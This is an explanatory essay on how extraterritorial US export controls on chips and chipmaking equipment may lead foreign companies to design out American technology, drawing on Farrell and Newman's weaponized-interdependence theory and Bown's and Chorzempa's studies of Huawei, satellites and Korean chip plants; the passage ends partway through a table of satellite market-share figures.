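# Farrell, Newman, Bown and Chorzempa on how US export controls push others to escape American technology

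## How US export controls reach foreign companies

An export control is a government rule that bans or requires a licence for the sale of certain goods, software or know-how to particular countries or users, or for particular uses. Most of these rules bind companies in the country that issues them. The United States also applies some of its controls to companies elsewhere, which lawyers call extraterritorial controls. A manufacturer in Taiwan or the Netherlands may need a US licence to sell a product made at home because it used American machines or software to make the product.

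Four scholars have argued that export controls intended to keep American technology away from China also lead foreign companies to keep it out of their own products, so that they can escape US control. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman are political scientists. Chad Bown and Martin Chorzempa study trade and economics at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a research institute in Washington. None of the four opposes export controls as such. Bown accepts that they can be the best policy for a real security threat, and Chorzempa accepts them where the United States is the only supplier or where allies join in.

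A company escapes a rule by changing whatever brings it under the rule, so the details of the rules come first.

### The Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

The US Commerce Department controls exports of commercial goods through its Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. A listing on its own covers only goods already under US jurisdiction: anything shipped from the United States, US-made goods wherever they are, and foreign-made goods in which controlled American content exceeds a set share of the value, usually 25 per cent. A foreign manufacturer can therefore keep selling to a listed customer if it replaces enough American parts to bring its goods below that share.

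The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) brings goods made abroad under US control if their makers used specified US technology, software or equipment, even when the goods contain nothing American. *Out of Control*, Teter's legal study from the summer of 2026, sets out three tests for whether the rule applies: what the product is, what went into making it, and where or to whom it is going.

Older versions of the rule use all three. The version for national-security goods, for example, applies only to products that the department has classed as sensitive, and only when they go to certain countries. The department has dropped the product test for some companies on the Entity List and marks those companies with a footnote. Teter counts more than 150 footnoted entities connected with Huawei, nearly 100 that the US government accuses of supporting Chinese AI, and over a dozen chip factories. On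 Teter's reading, even an old laptop or a robot vacuum cleaner can need a licence if it is going to one of these entities.

The test of inputs is easy to meet. An item meets it if its maker used controlled American technology or software directly, or if the factory or a "major component" of it is the product of such technology. A major component can be any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Almost all advanced chip factories contain American machines.

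Suppose a German company designs a power-management chip for mobile phones and hires a factory in Taiwan to make it. The chip has no American parts, and no American has worked on it. But the factory etches and coats its silicon wafers with machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research and inspects them with machines from KLA, all US companies. A phone maker in Shenzhen, which is on the Entity List with one of the footnotes, orders a million chips. Because the American machines are major components of the factory, the chips fall under US control, and the German company needs a licence from Washington to ship them from Taiwan to China. It can send the same chips to an unlisted phone maker in Seoul without one. Redesigning the chip would not help, so the company would have to find a factory without American equipment.

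A real case had much the same structure. Seagate, a maker of hard disks incorporated in Ireland, lawfully sent machines to its factories in Singapore. The factories used them to coat disks, and Seagate sold the finished drives, which were not sensitive goods, to Huawei. The sales broke the rule because the drives were made with those machines, and Seagate paid a $300 million penalty. Teter presents the case as a sign that the rule has moved away from its security purpose. The case is weaker evidence than it appears of how far Washington can reach into foreign business, because Seagate runs much of its business from California and could hardly ignore an American regulator. Against a company with no American offices, Washington's main threat is to cut off the machines, parts and software that the company buys from American suppliers. This leverage, the ability to change what others do by threatening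 or imposing a cut-off, lasts only as long as the company needs those suppliers.

### How the reach grew

The rule dates from 1959. Until 2019 it covered military goods and satellites, and few people outside those industries had reason to notice it. The main steps since then are these:

- May 2019: the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List. Foreign factories could still make most of its chips.
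- August 2020: the department widened the FDPR to cover chips made anywhere with specified US technology or equipment, if Huawei was a party to the sale. A narrower change in May had covered chips of Huawei's own design.
- 7 October 2022: new rules restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making advanced chips, with new versions of the FDPR for advanced chips and supercomputers.
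- 2 December 2024: the department extended the FDPR to chipmaking equipment from foreign manufacturers, but exempted equipment shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries.
- 19 November 2026: a rule on remote access brought in licences for advanced chips in data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.
- Pending in December 2026: the MATCH Act, a bill that would press the Netherlands and Japan to copy American controls on chipmaking equipment.

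The controls have expanded unevenly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, which would have added tens of thousands of names. It suspended the extension for a year in November 2025 as part of a deal with Beijing and, according to Teter, intended to restore it in November 2026. A foreign company deciding whether to keep an American supplier for the next ten years therefore has to guess how the rules will change.

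The remote-access rule covers the renting of chips, which earlier controls had mostly left alone. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced Nvidia processor could still rent one in, say, Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of chip capacity, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, rates at roughly 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data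 centres that share their workloads over a network count as one.

The rule sets no minimum share of American content, so a controlled chip stays controlled after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server. The rule also applies when an operator changes customers long after buying the chips, and operators who already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The same package requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying customers headquartered in the United States. Two neighbouring data centres in Johor could face different rules for the same processor, depending on who owns them.

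### The MATCH Act

The December 2024 exemption left Dutch and Japanese toolmakers freer than their American competitors. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan still may, and that these machines need constant attention from engineers who work at the factory full time.

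The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act would set the allies a deadline for matching American controls on both sales and servicing, after which the Commerce Department would impose the controls itself. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the bill's Senate sponsor, says the bill targets equipment that China cannot make itself, such as immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with deep ultraviolet light. The bill would also cut off every factory run by five Chinese companies: CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC.

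Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which Representative Baumgartner offered in April, US agencies would list the "key chokepoint" equipment within 90 days of enactment, while diplomats asked allied governments to control it. By day 240, the agencies would either certify that every allied supplier country had done so or name those that had not. Commerce would then have to extend US controls to equipment from the named countries, if necessary by restricting the use of American components in the machines. It could lift the controls once an ally adopted its own, and the law would expire after five years. Other accounts of the bill, including one from Tom's Hardware, give the allies 150 days.

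The goods that the bill would keep out of the targeted factories include foreign products with any controlled American content. Under the usual 25 per cent threshold, a toolmaker can escape the controls by replacing only some of its American parts. Under the bill, it would have to replace them all, which is far harder but worth far more to a company that manages it.

As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law, but it is close. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. By July its supporters were trying to add it and two other measures to the annual defence bill, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan on 3 December, according to Political Wire's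 *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed. By then negotiators had softened the servicing provision. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, which an earlier draft had banned outright. Congressional leaders had yet to release the final text. They want a vote before the year-end recess, according to 葉 (2026) in the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

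European governments object strongly to the bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported in November that the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that if the bill passes, the government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the European Union, according to Bloomberg and Reuters reports cited by Ma (2026) in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech*. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Two days later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", as quoted by Chen (2026) in *US bid to extend China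 tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*. These objections are diplomacy aimed at stopping or weakening the bill, so they are poor evidence on whether ASML will change what goes into its machines.

Such diplomacy has worked before. In 1982, ChinaTalk recalls, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to continue, and Washington backed down within months. ChinaTalk doubts the parallel holds, since the Americans have been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years and the bill threatens particular companies more than national security. The prospects are worse in court. Teter thinks the broadest versions of the FDPR probably violate international law, but concludes that foreign governments have no effective forum in which to challenge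 them and that companies would be unlikely to win.

### Four kinds of escape

A country or company that can neither block nor tolerate an export control can change its business so that the control affects it less. Debate about these controls often conflates four ways of doing this.

A targeted country becomes self-sufficient when it replaces foreign technology with its own. ChinaTalk expects that if ASML's engineers stopped servicing machines in China, the Chinese engineers who now do much of that work would stay, and RSLaser, a Beijing company, might supply replacement light sources. Chinese etching and deposition machines are already at or near the standard that advanced chips require, but Chinese lithography machines are not. Self-sufficiency weakens American leverage over China because a cut-off does little harm to a buyer with a substitute at home. It does not show that anyone outside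 China has turned away from American suppliers.

Backfilling occurs when foreign companies make sales that US companies are no longer allowed to make. If a Chinese factory cannot buy an etching machine from Lam Research and buys one from Tokyo Electron instead, the US restriction has mostly moved an order from California to Japan. But the Japanese machine may well contain American components, in which case Tokyo Electron remains as dependent on them as before. Not every sale by a company in an allied country is backfilling. When ASML services its own lithography machines, it takes no business from an American rival, because no US company makes such machines.

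US companies can also move production abroad. This helped them most when controls applied mainly to goods leaving American soil. It helps less under the FDPR, because goods from a new plant in Singapore may still be the product of American technology. An American company still controls the technology after the move, but the factory, its workforce and in time some of its suppliers are abroad. Washington then has to rely more on extraterritorial rules that the host government may resist.

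Designing out means changing a product or production line so that it no longer contains or depends on US technology. The relevant companies are in third countries. They could include a Dutch toolmaker that replaces an American laser, a Korean chip factory that chooses a Japanese machine over an American one, or a data-centre operator in Malaysia that looks for processors designed and made without American technology. Teter lists among the risks of the expanded rule that foreign companies will become more reluctant to rely on US products. This is a forecast, and the legal argument around it gives a reason for companies to design out US technology but no count of those that have.

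Designing out is the only kind of escape that bears directly on whether foreign companies are driving American technology out. The Dutch toolmaker could have kept buying the American laser but chose not to because of what Washington might later forbid, whereas the Chinese factory had to turn to a Chinese supplier because Washington had forbidden the sale. Designing out is also the only kind of escape that can remove a foreign-made machine from American jurisdiction. That jurisdiction depends on the American technology in the machine or used to design or make it, so once none remains, the FDPR no longer applies to the machine, whoever the customer is.

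One decision can belong to two of these categories. A Japanese toolmaker that removes American parts to take over Lam's customers in China is both designing out and backfilling. Its sales would look the same in trade figures as those of a competitor that had kept every American part, so a rise in Japanese exports to China is not enough evidence alone that any company has designed out American parts.

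## Farrell and Newman's theory of why states and companies leave a network

A toolmaker that redesigns its products to remove an American part pays now to avoid a restriction that Washington may never impose. Farrell and Newman gave a general account of when such a choice makes sense in *Weaponized Interdependence*, an article published in *International Security* in 2019. The title is their term for a state's use of hubs under its authority to spy on or coerce others. A hub is a point through which an unusually large share of a network's connections run. Most of the article concerns bank messages and internet traffic, and it makes its argument about leaving a network only in the last few pages.

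### Why networks have hubs

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. In most large networks, a few nodes have a great many ties and the rest have few. Farrell and Newman explain this with earlier research on networks and innovation. Newcomers are slightly more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties (preferential attachment), and over the years this gives it a large advantage. Some services also become more valuable as more people use them (the network effect). For example, a bank gets more from a messaging system that reaches 10,000 other banks than from one that reaches 50. Organisations at the centre also learn by doing, because they see more of what goes on, and others connect to them to keep up.

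An established hub is hard to leave because a rival has to offer something better and also persuade many users to move at about the same time. Few people will quit Facebook for a more private service if their friends stay behind. Farrell and Newman think such imbalances tend to grow, whereas the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected them to shrink as new connections filled the gaps.

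Businesses built these hubs for profit and efficiency, and governments later used them for other purposes. A government can exploit a hub only if it has legal or physical authority over it and the domestic laws and agencies needed to give its operators orders. It can then read what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. It can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. A government with authority over a hub but incomplete institutions may be able to do only one of these.

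### SWIFT and the internet

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries the messages banks use to instruct each other to make payments. In the 1970s the New York bank now called Citibank developed a messaging system that it hoped to sell to other banks. European banks and Citibank's American competitors feared becoming dependent on it, so they built SWIFT as a cooperative, with headquarters near Brussels. SWIFT grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Farrell and Newman tell this history to show how a hub grows, but it also shows that users can avoid a hub fairly easily before everyone has joined it.

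Governments wanted SWIFT's records years before they could get them. In 1992 an international body that combats money laundering asked for access, and SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator. The US Treasury was then on SWIFT's side. Farrell told the economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence*, that Treasury officials saw protecting the financial system from America's own security agencies as part of their job. After the attacks of September 2001, the Treasury subpoenaed the data, and SWIFT, which kept a copy of its records in Virginia, gave in. Nearly every major bank already used SWIFT by 2000, so its importance to banking cannot explain the change. This is good evidence that institutions matter independently of the hub's importance.

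The chokepoint came into use in 2012. In January an American campaign group wrote to SWIFT accusing Iran of using the system to pay for its nuclear programme. In February the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT, and in March the European Union banned messaging services for Iranian institutions on its sanctions list. SWIFT then disconnected them, including Iran's central bank. Ending the ban was one of Iran's main demands in the talks that produced the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran was under many other sanctions by then, so the episode is better evidence that the cut-off hurt Iran than that it made Iran negotiate.

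Farrell and Newman expected this chokepoint to work as long as the United States and Europe agreed. In 2018 the Trump administration left the nuclear deal and threatened to restore the cut-off, and the EU resisted. SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions anyway, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Washington evidently needed European consent less than the theory implied. The same pressure led Heiko Maas, then Germany's foreign minister, to call for European payment channels outside American reach.

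The United States could monitor other countries' internet traffic but did not cut them off. Roughly 300 cables carry 97 per cent of the traffic between continents, and by one estimate 70 per cent of the world's web traffic passed through Northern Virginia. Under a programme called PRISM, the National Security Agency could compel American technology companies to hand over foreigners' data, and it copied more data from the cables with AT&T's help. But no American agency had the means to make Google or Facebook cut other countries off. Successive administrations also believed that an open internet served American interests and American business. It is therefore unclear from this case whether the government held back because it lacked the means to exclude other countries or because it preferred not to.

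Farrell and Newman call their two cases, finance and the internet, a "plausibility probe", meaning a check that a theory is worth testing further. They chose these cases partly because many people thought of both networks as decentralised, which makes the hubs they found more striking. But both networks had strong hubs within American reach. They mention oil as a market without hubs, because buyers have many sellers to choose from, but they do not study it as a case. Two cases chosen this way can show that coercion through hubs happens and roughly how it works, but not how often it happens. Users did not leave the network in either case.

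### When leaving pays

The argument about escape is therefore more speculative than the argument about coercion. Farrell and Newman write that the more a state exploits its hubs, the more others will act in ways that could weaken those hubs. States that fear being cut off may withdraw from the network, try to reshape it, or look for ways to use it against its owner. They are locked in only while the benefits of staying exceed the costs. A one-sentence footnote extends the point to companies, which may disentangle themselves once state control costs them more than the network saves them. Designing out depends more on that footnote than on anything in the two cases.

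All the examples are of governments. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. After Western governments threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT in 2014, Vladimir Putin said that more and more countries wanted to depend less on the dollar. Russia later explored a payment system based on blockchain, which needs no central operator. China set out to make more of its own chips after Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE. Most of these examples show plans to leave a network, which are weak evidence that anybody has left.

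Farrell and Newman think rivals may slowly weaken a network, but rapid change would probably require America's allies to take part. Western European states already control some hubs or could credibly build alternatives. In 2019 they thought these allies still gained more than they lost from American dominance. The European response to the SWIFT subpoenas supports this view, since governments accepted the surveillance once Washington shared what it learned.

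The threshold is in tension with the earlier claim that hubs lock their users in. If one user can do little to change a network, a company may have to stay however much it dislikes the controls. Farrell and Newman answer that networks resist change in the short to medium term but can change over a longer one. They also say that they do not precisely predict which strategies rivals will choose, which makes the theory hard to test. One can always explain a company's decision to stay by saying that the benefits still outweighed the disadvantages, and a decision to leave by saying that they no longer did. A fair test requires an estimate of both before the company decides.

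An invented example shows what such an estimate would involve. A toolmaker outside the United States earns $50 million a year in China. Its machines contain one American part, and replacing that part with an equally good foreign one would cost $3 million a year. If the part is the only thing that brings the machines under US control, the switch protects the whole $50 million. It pays once the chance of losing those earnings in a given year exceeds 3 divided by 50, or 6 per cent. The threshold moves a long way when the details change:

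| Version of the example | Yearly cost of switching | Yearly earnings protected | Switching pays if the yearly risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American part | $3m | $50m | 6% |
| The switch also needs a $20m redesign, spread over ten years | $5m | $50m | 10% |
| The company must replace ten such parts | $30m | $50m | 60% |
| The company earns twice as much in China | $3m | $100m | 3% |
| The FDPR still covers the machines | $3m | $0 | It never pays |

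In the last version, the company makes its machines with American equipment, so the machines stay under US control whatever parts they contain, and the company is no safer for the $3 million a year it has spent. Some current rules come close to this. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno (2025), cites a finding by the research firm Rhodium Group that under the December 2024 rules a single American chip can be enough for Washington to claim jurisdiction. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers are exempt from those rules for now, though the MATCH Act could end the exemption.

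Tougher controls can therefore either encourage or discourage companies from escaping American technology. They raise the risk of losing Chinese business, which makes escape more attractive, but by covering more parts or production equipment they also make escape more expensive or impossible. Unpredictable controls raise the risk without making escape harder, so a government that keeps announcing and suspending rules may give companies more reason to design out American parts than one that sets a strict rule and keeps to it.

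If a bank leaves SWIFT on its own, it loses touch with every bank that stays, whereas the toolmaker needs only one other supplier that can make the part. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2021), which he edited with Farrell and Newman, Drezner makes the general point that dependence between two parties is easier to change than dependence on a whole network. The toolmaker's problem is technical. It does not need anyone else to move with it, but it is stuck if nobody outside the United States can make a good enough laser.

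### From escape to retaliation

Farrell and Newman's 2023 book, *Underground Empire*, adds the history of the institutions. Newman told Krugman that it traces how, after September 2001, different American bureaucracies came to recognize places in the world economy where they could watch others or shut them out.

In the same interview, recorded in September 2026, Farrell said that he and Newman had always thought the arrangement was "not an equilibrium", meaning it would not stay as it was. The more the United States used its chokepoints, the more others would defend themselves or retaliate. This is a bolder claim than they made in their 2019 article, where they called the networks "enduring, but not immutable" and allowed that European efforts to build alternatives might collapse in infighting. Farrell added that the arrangement was unstable "unless the weaponizing power was extremely careful".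 A hub that lasted would therefore not count against the theory if its owner had used it sparingly, so anyone testing the theory has to define careful use.

By 2025, when Farrell and Newman published *The Weaponized World Economy* in Foreign Affairs, other powers had chokepoints of their own, and the United States had to defend itself against them. Their October 2026 essay in the same magazine, written with Yeling Tan, describes what happens when every large power uses and guards against chokepoints. As Farrell (2026) summarises it in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, governments have come to see the world economy as a set of chokepoints to hold or to deny to their enemies. They count their own leverage but neglect the effects of many countries building it up at once. Each country makes others feel threatened, they respond in kind, and all end up less safe. The political scientist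 Robert Jervis analysed the same trap, the security dilemma, decades ago. Farrell credits David Bulman and Matt Ferchen with independently naming the economic version the "economic security dilemma".

China already copies the American method. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it has told South Korea not to export equipment containing Chinese rare earths to US military contractors. Beijing might also withhold rare earths from ASML if the company obeys Washington. In the toolmaker example, that would be another disadvantage of remaining subject to American rules.

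Retaliation is a different response from leaving. A government that controls something Washington needs may be able to deter a cut-off while its companies go on buying American machines, and this might even make designing out American technology less urgent. Allied leaders now talk about American power as a danger in a way that Farrell and Newman did not yet see in 2019. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman 2026) opens with Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, telling the World Economic Forum that great powers were using economic integration as a weapon. But a country that shares Carney's alarm could respond by acquiring leverage, designing out American technology, or both.

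### Doubts about leaving and about power

Drezner doubts that anyone can easily leave the largest networks, because rival powers find it extremely hard to build a competing network from scratch. He called Russian, Chinese and European attempts to move away from the dollar "fitful at best and feeble at worst". When he wrote, the dollar looked stronger against its rivals than it had a decade earlier. He also argues that hubs make it easier to attempt coercion through chokepoints, especially against allies, but that this does not guarantee success. American financial sanctions had won no concessions from Iran or Venezuela.

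His evidence on goods supports the opposite conclusion. China withheld rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010 and appeared to get its way, but this weakened its power to coerce in the long run. Drezner also notes that states have been warier of joining energy and transport networks that a foreign government plainly controls. Buyers of rare earths only had to find or develop other suppliers, while holders of dollars need others to accept a different currency. Chipmaking parts are more like rare earths in this respect, although a good laser is much harder to replace.

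Lind and Mastanduno are more sceptical about how powerful chokepoints are in practice. They question the image in *Underground Empire* of Washington as "a spider at the heart of a global web" and draw a comparison with CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan kept military technology from the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1994.

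CoCom's lists grew whenever relations with Moscow worsened, and members increasingly asked for exemptions. The Soviet Union stole or smuggled much of what it wanted. The US Defense Department calculated that this theft and smuggling cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Allied companies sold the Soviets some of the rest. Toshiba turned down a Soviet request for advanced milling machines, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar ones. It and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied equipment that made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track. Allied governments also defied Washington openly, as in the pipeline dispute of 1982. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that chokepoint controls work best in the short term, before their targets adapt and the coalition weakens.

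This conclusion fits Farrell and Newman's view that American power can wear away, but CoCom provides little evidence about foreign companies designing American parts out of their products. The Soviet Union mostly got around the controls by obtaining Western goods in secret, while the allies mostly did so by defying Washington or breaking the rules. Lind and Mastanduno's evidence on companies removing American parts comes from the satellite industry and from other analysts' expectations.

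Their comparison shows that allied companies now have much more to lose. Trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The more a toolmaker earns in China, the smaller the risk of US restrictions needed to justify replacing an American part, provided that the replacement takes its machines out of American control.

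## Bown's and Chorzempa's studies of Huawei, satellites and Korean chip plants

Farrell and Newman explain how a government gets power over a network, while Bown and Chorzempa ask what the government gains and loses when it uses that power to block a sale.

### When a control is the best policy

In his May 2020 paper *Export Controls*, Bown sets out a simple model in which the United States is a "large" supplier of chipmaking equipment, meaning that the world price rises if it exports less. Suppose the equipment does harm only when it goes abroad, for example by helping a hostile army, and buyer and seller ignore that harm when they agree a price, which makes it what economists call a negative externality. The best remedy acts directly on the source of the harm, which here is the export, and if the harm is large enough, the best policy is a complete ban.

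Now suppose there is no threat but Washington imposes the ban anyway. More machines stay in the United States, their price there falls, and American chipmakers gain. American toolmakers lose more than the chipmakers gain, but a government that favours chipmakers may accept that. Abroad, machines become more expensive for companies such as TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes chips to other companies' designs. Toolmakers in Japan and South Korea earn more, though not enough to offset their customers' losses. Chipmakers' costs also fall as they produce more, which gives American chipmakers a further advantage. Bown calls this a beggar-thy-neighbour policy, and the country it harms may be an ally.

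An ally often cannot tell whether a US ban has a security or a commercial motive. Washington may have to keep its evidence secret to protect a source, and in 2018 the Trump administration cited national security when it put tariffs on steel from allied countries. An ally that suspects a commercial motive has reason to expect more controls, so switching to non-American suppliers looks more worthwhile. The ban also raises those suppliers' profits just when customers most want an alternative. Both effects follow from Bown's model, although he does not apply it to designing out American technology.

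A justified control also fails if somebody else sells the same thing. In February 2020 the Trump administration considered stopping General Electric from selling jet engines to China. Unless Britain also stopped Rolls-Royce, China would still get engines and General Electric would lose the business. Congress had foreseen this problem in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which tells officials to seek allied support for new controls on emerging technologies. Bown reads the act as saying Washington should drop a control that other countries have not adopted within three years, but the clause he quotes only lets officials decide whether to keep it.

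### ZTE and Huawei

China got its first warning from the ZTE case. The company had settled with Washington in March 2017 over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. On 15 April 2018 the Commerce Department ruled that ZTE had broken the settlement and barred it from buying American technology. Chorzempa and von Daniels (2023), in *New US Export Controls*, call the ban a "corporate death sentence". In May President Trump, who was in trade talks with Xi Jinping, overruled the department, and a new settlement took effect in July.

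Bown suggests that fear of a cut-off may have led Beijing to spend more on its own chip industry. That fear can only have added to an existing effort, because China had published plans in 2014 and 2015 to make more of its own chips.

In *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, Bown (2020) describes the May 2019 decision to put Huawei on the Entity List as both too broad and too narrow. The listing stopped sales of American chips for Huawei's smartphones as well as for the 5G base stations that worried Washington, yet Huawei could still buy chips from TSMC and Samsung. The US Semiconductor Industry Association reported in 2020 that a 5G network needed more than 50 critical kinds of chip and that only three might be hard to find outside the United States. The association wanted looser controls, but Huawei's purchases supported its claim.

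Bown also argues that US exporters lacked market power because their sales made up only 5 per cent of China's chip imports. That figure understates the importance of American companies because it covers only chips shipped from the United States. More than 55 per cent of US chipmakers' capacity to process silicon wafers was abroad, mostly in Singapore, Taiwan, Europe and Japan, and companies such as Qualcomm had no factories and paid others to make their chips. According to Chorzempa and von Daniels, the listing gave US companies a reason to move production abroad so that they could legally supply Huawei. Foreign companies were backfilling at the same time. In both cases the factories went on using American machines, so neither response was designing out.

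The 2020 FDPR used those machines to close this gap. Three Californian toolmakers held more than 40 per cent of the world market for chipmaking equipment, and three US-based companies supplied about 85 per cent of chip-design software. TSMC had to choose between its American machines and Huawei's business. In his May paper Bown called the plan a bet that could fail if Japan and South Korea kept selling equipment without similar conditions. TSMC gave up Huawei as a customer, and by November Huawei was selling off part of its smartphone business. Chorzempa and von Daniels describe the rule as a serious blow that the company survived.

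The most alarming forecast of the time came in March 2020, in a Boston Consulting Group study for the Semiconductor Industry Association. It predicted that many foreign companies would choose China over American suppliers, and that US companies would lose tens of billions of dollars a year, spend less on research and fall further behind. That did not happen in 2020, but TSMC could hardly have replaced so many machines within months, so its choice shows little about what it might do over fifteen years. Bown asked how long foreign chipmakers would need to find substitutes, and at what cost, but did not offer an answer.

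SEMI, the toolmakers' association, predicted in August 2020 that the new rule would lead foreign customers to "call for the design-out of U.S. technology". It said the narrower rule of May had already reduced sales of American goods to companies unconnected with Huawei by $17 million. That was little in an industry where a single lithography machine could cost more than $120 million.

At first, Chinese buyers stockpiled chips and equipment, so China's purchases from the United States rose during 2020. Rising American sales at such a time may mean that customers expect to lose their supplier. In *The Missing Chips*, Bown (2021) names the sudden change in US trade policy as one of the biggest causes of the worldwide chip shortage that followed.

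The closest parallel to designing out in Bown's December paper involves Japan and South Korea. In July 2019, during a dispute about wartime history, Japan threatened to restrict three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Japan supplied more than 90 per cent of South Korea's imports of two of them. It never cut off the supply, but a threat from a friendly country was enough to start the search for a substitute. By June 2020 a sister company of the chipmaker SK Hynix was mass-producing an etching gas and preparing to make photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. However, an etching gas is far easier to replace than an etching machine.

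### Why designing out costs leverage

In March 2023, Chorzempa and von Daniels called the designing out of American technology a threat "on the horizon." They argued that the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) makes companies outside China aware that an American component could bring their products under US control. American suppliers may be safe where their technology is indispensable, but elsewhere rivals may win customers by selling products without this liability. They did not name any company that had already designed out American technology.

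Each time a company designs an American part out of its products, Washington has less to withhold in the future. The paper adds that the less China depends on American technology, the less the United States will know about China's strengths and weaknesses. For instance, an American company that services machines in a Chinese factory can see roughly what the factory can make. Washington loses this knowledge even when a control works perfectly and no one designs out American parts, because the American engineers have to leave.

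The authors accept controls where the United States is the only supplier, or where there is a strong moral reason to refuse a sale, such as likely human rights abuses. Otherwise they want a coalition that includes the other countries able to supply the goods. Companies must also be able to understand the rules. The October 2022 controls ran to 139 pages, largely because officials were trying to keep them narrow. Rules this complex lead some companies to break them by accident and others to give up lawful business.

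Chorzempa had made a similar case three years earlier in *For Effective Controls, Build Coalitions* (2020), a comment for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He wrote that controls on China work best against a well-defined threat that other suppliers also recognise. They are less likely to work if Washington is trying to hold back China's general development or is disguising an industrial policy. This is close to the distinction in Bown's model, but Chorzempa puts the emphasis on whether allies will cooperate.

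Allied companies can also escape the FDPR without redesigning their products if their governments cooperate with Washington. When the United States applied the rule to Russia in 2022, it exempted countries that adopted similar controls. Chorzempa and von Daniels recommend that the European Union seek the same treatment by adopting strong controls of its own. A European toolmaker would then answer to its own authorities instead of Washington, but it would still lose the Chinese sales that those controls forbid, which companies that design out American parts hope to keep.

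### The satellite precedent

Chorzempa's main historical evidence is the American satellite industry. In 1998, after two American manufacturers had allegedly helped China find out why its rockets were failing, Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's rules to the State Department's stricter rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Chorzempa's CNAS comment says the US share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. The 2023 paper gives the same fall but dates it to the decade after the United States tightened its controls in 1999. The period in the CNAS comment includes about four years before the tighter rules applied.

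The 2023 paper cites a study by a working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. The group's co-chair, Young (2009), summarised its 13 findings for Congress. He said the US share of world space markets was steadily declining but gave no percentages. The Aerospace Industries Association, which was lobbying for looser rules, gave similar figures, reported in Satellite Today's *AIA Pushes For Easing Export Controls On Satellites* (2009) and a month later by SatNews (2009). The Space Review, an online magazine, gives a smaller fall, as does Hoffner (2020) in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*. Hoffner also follows the figures beyond 2008, where most accounts stop.

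| Figures from | Before | After | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 73% in 1995 | 25% in 2005 | Commercial satellite market |
| Satellite Today | 73% before the 1998 law | 27% after it | Commercial satellite market |
| SatNews | About 70% in 1995 | 25% in 2005 | Export market |
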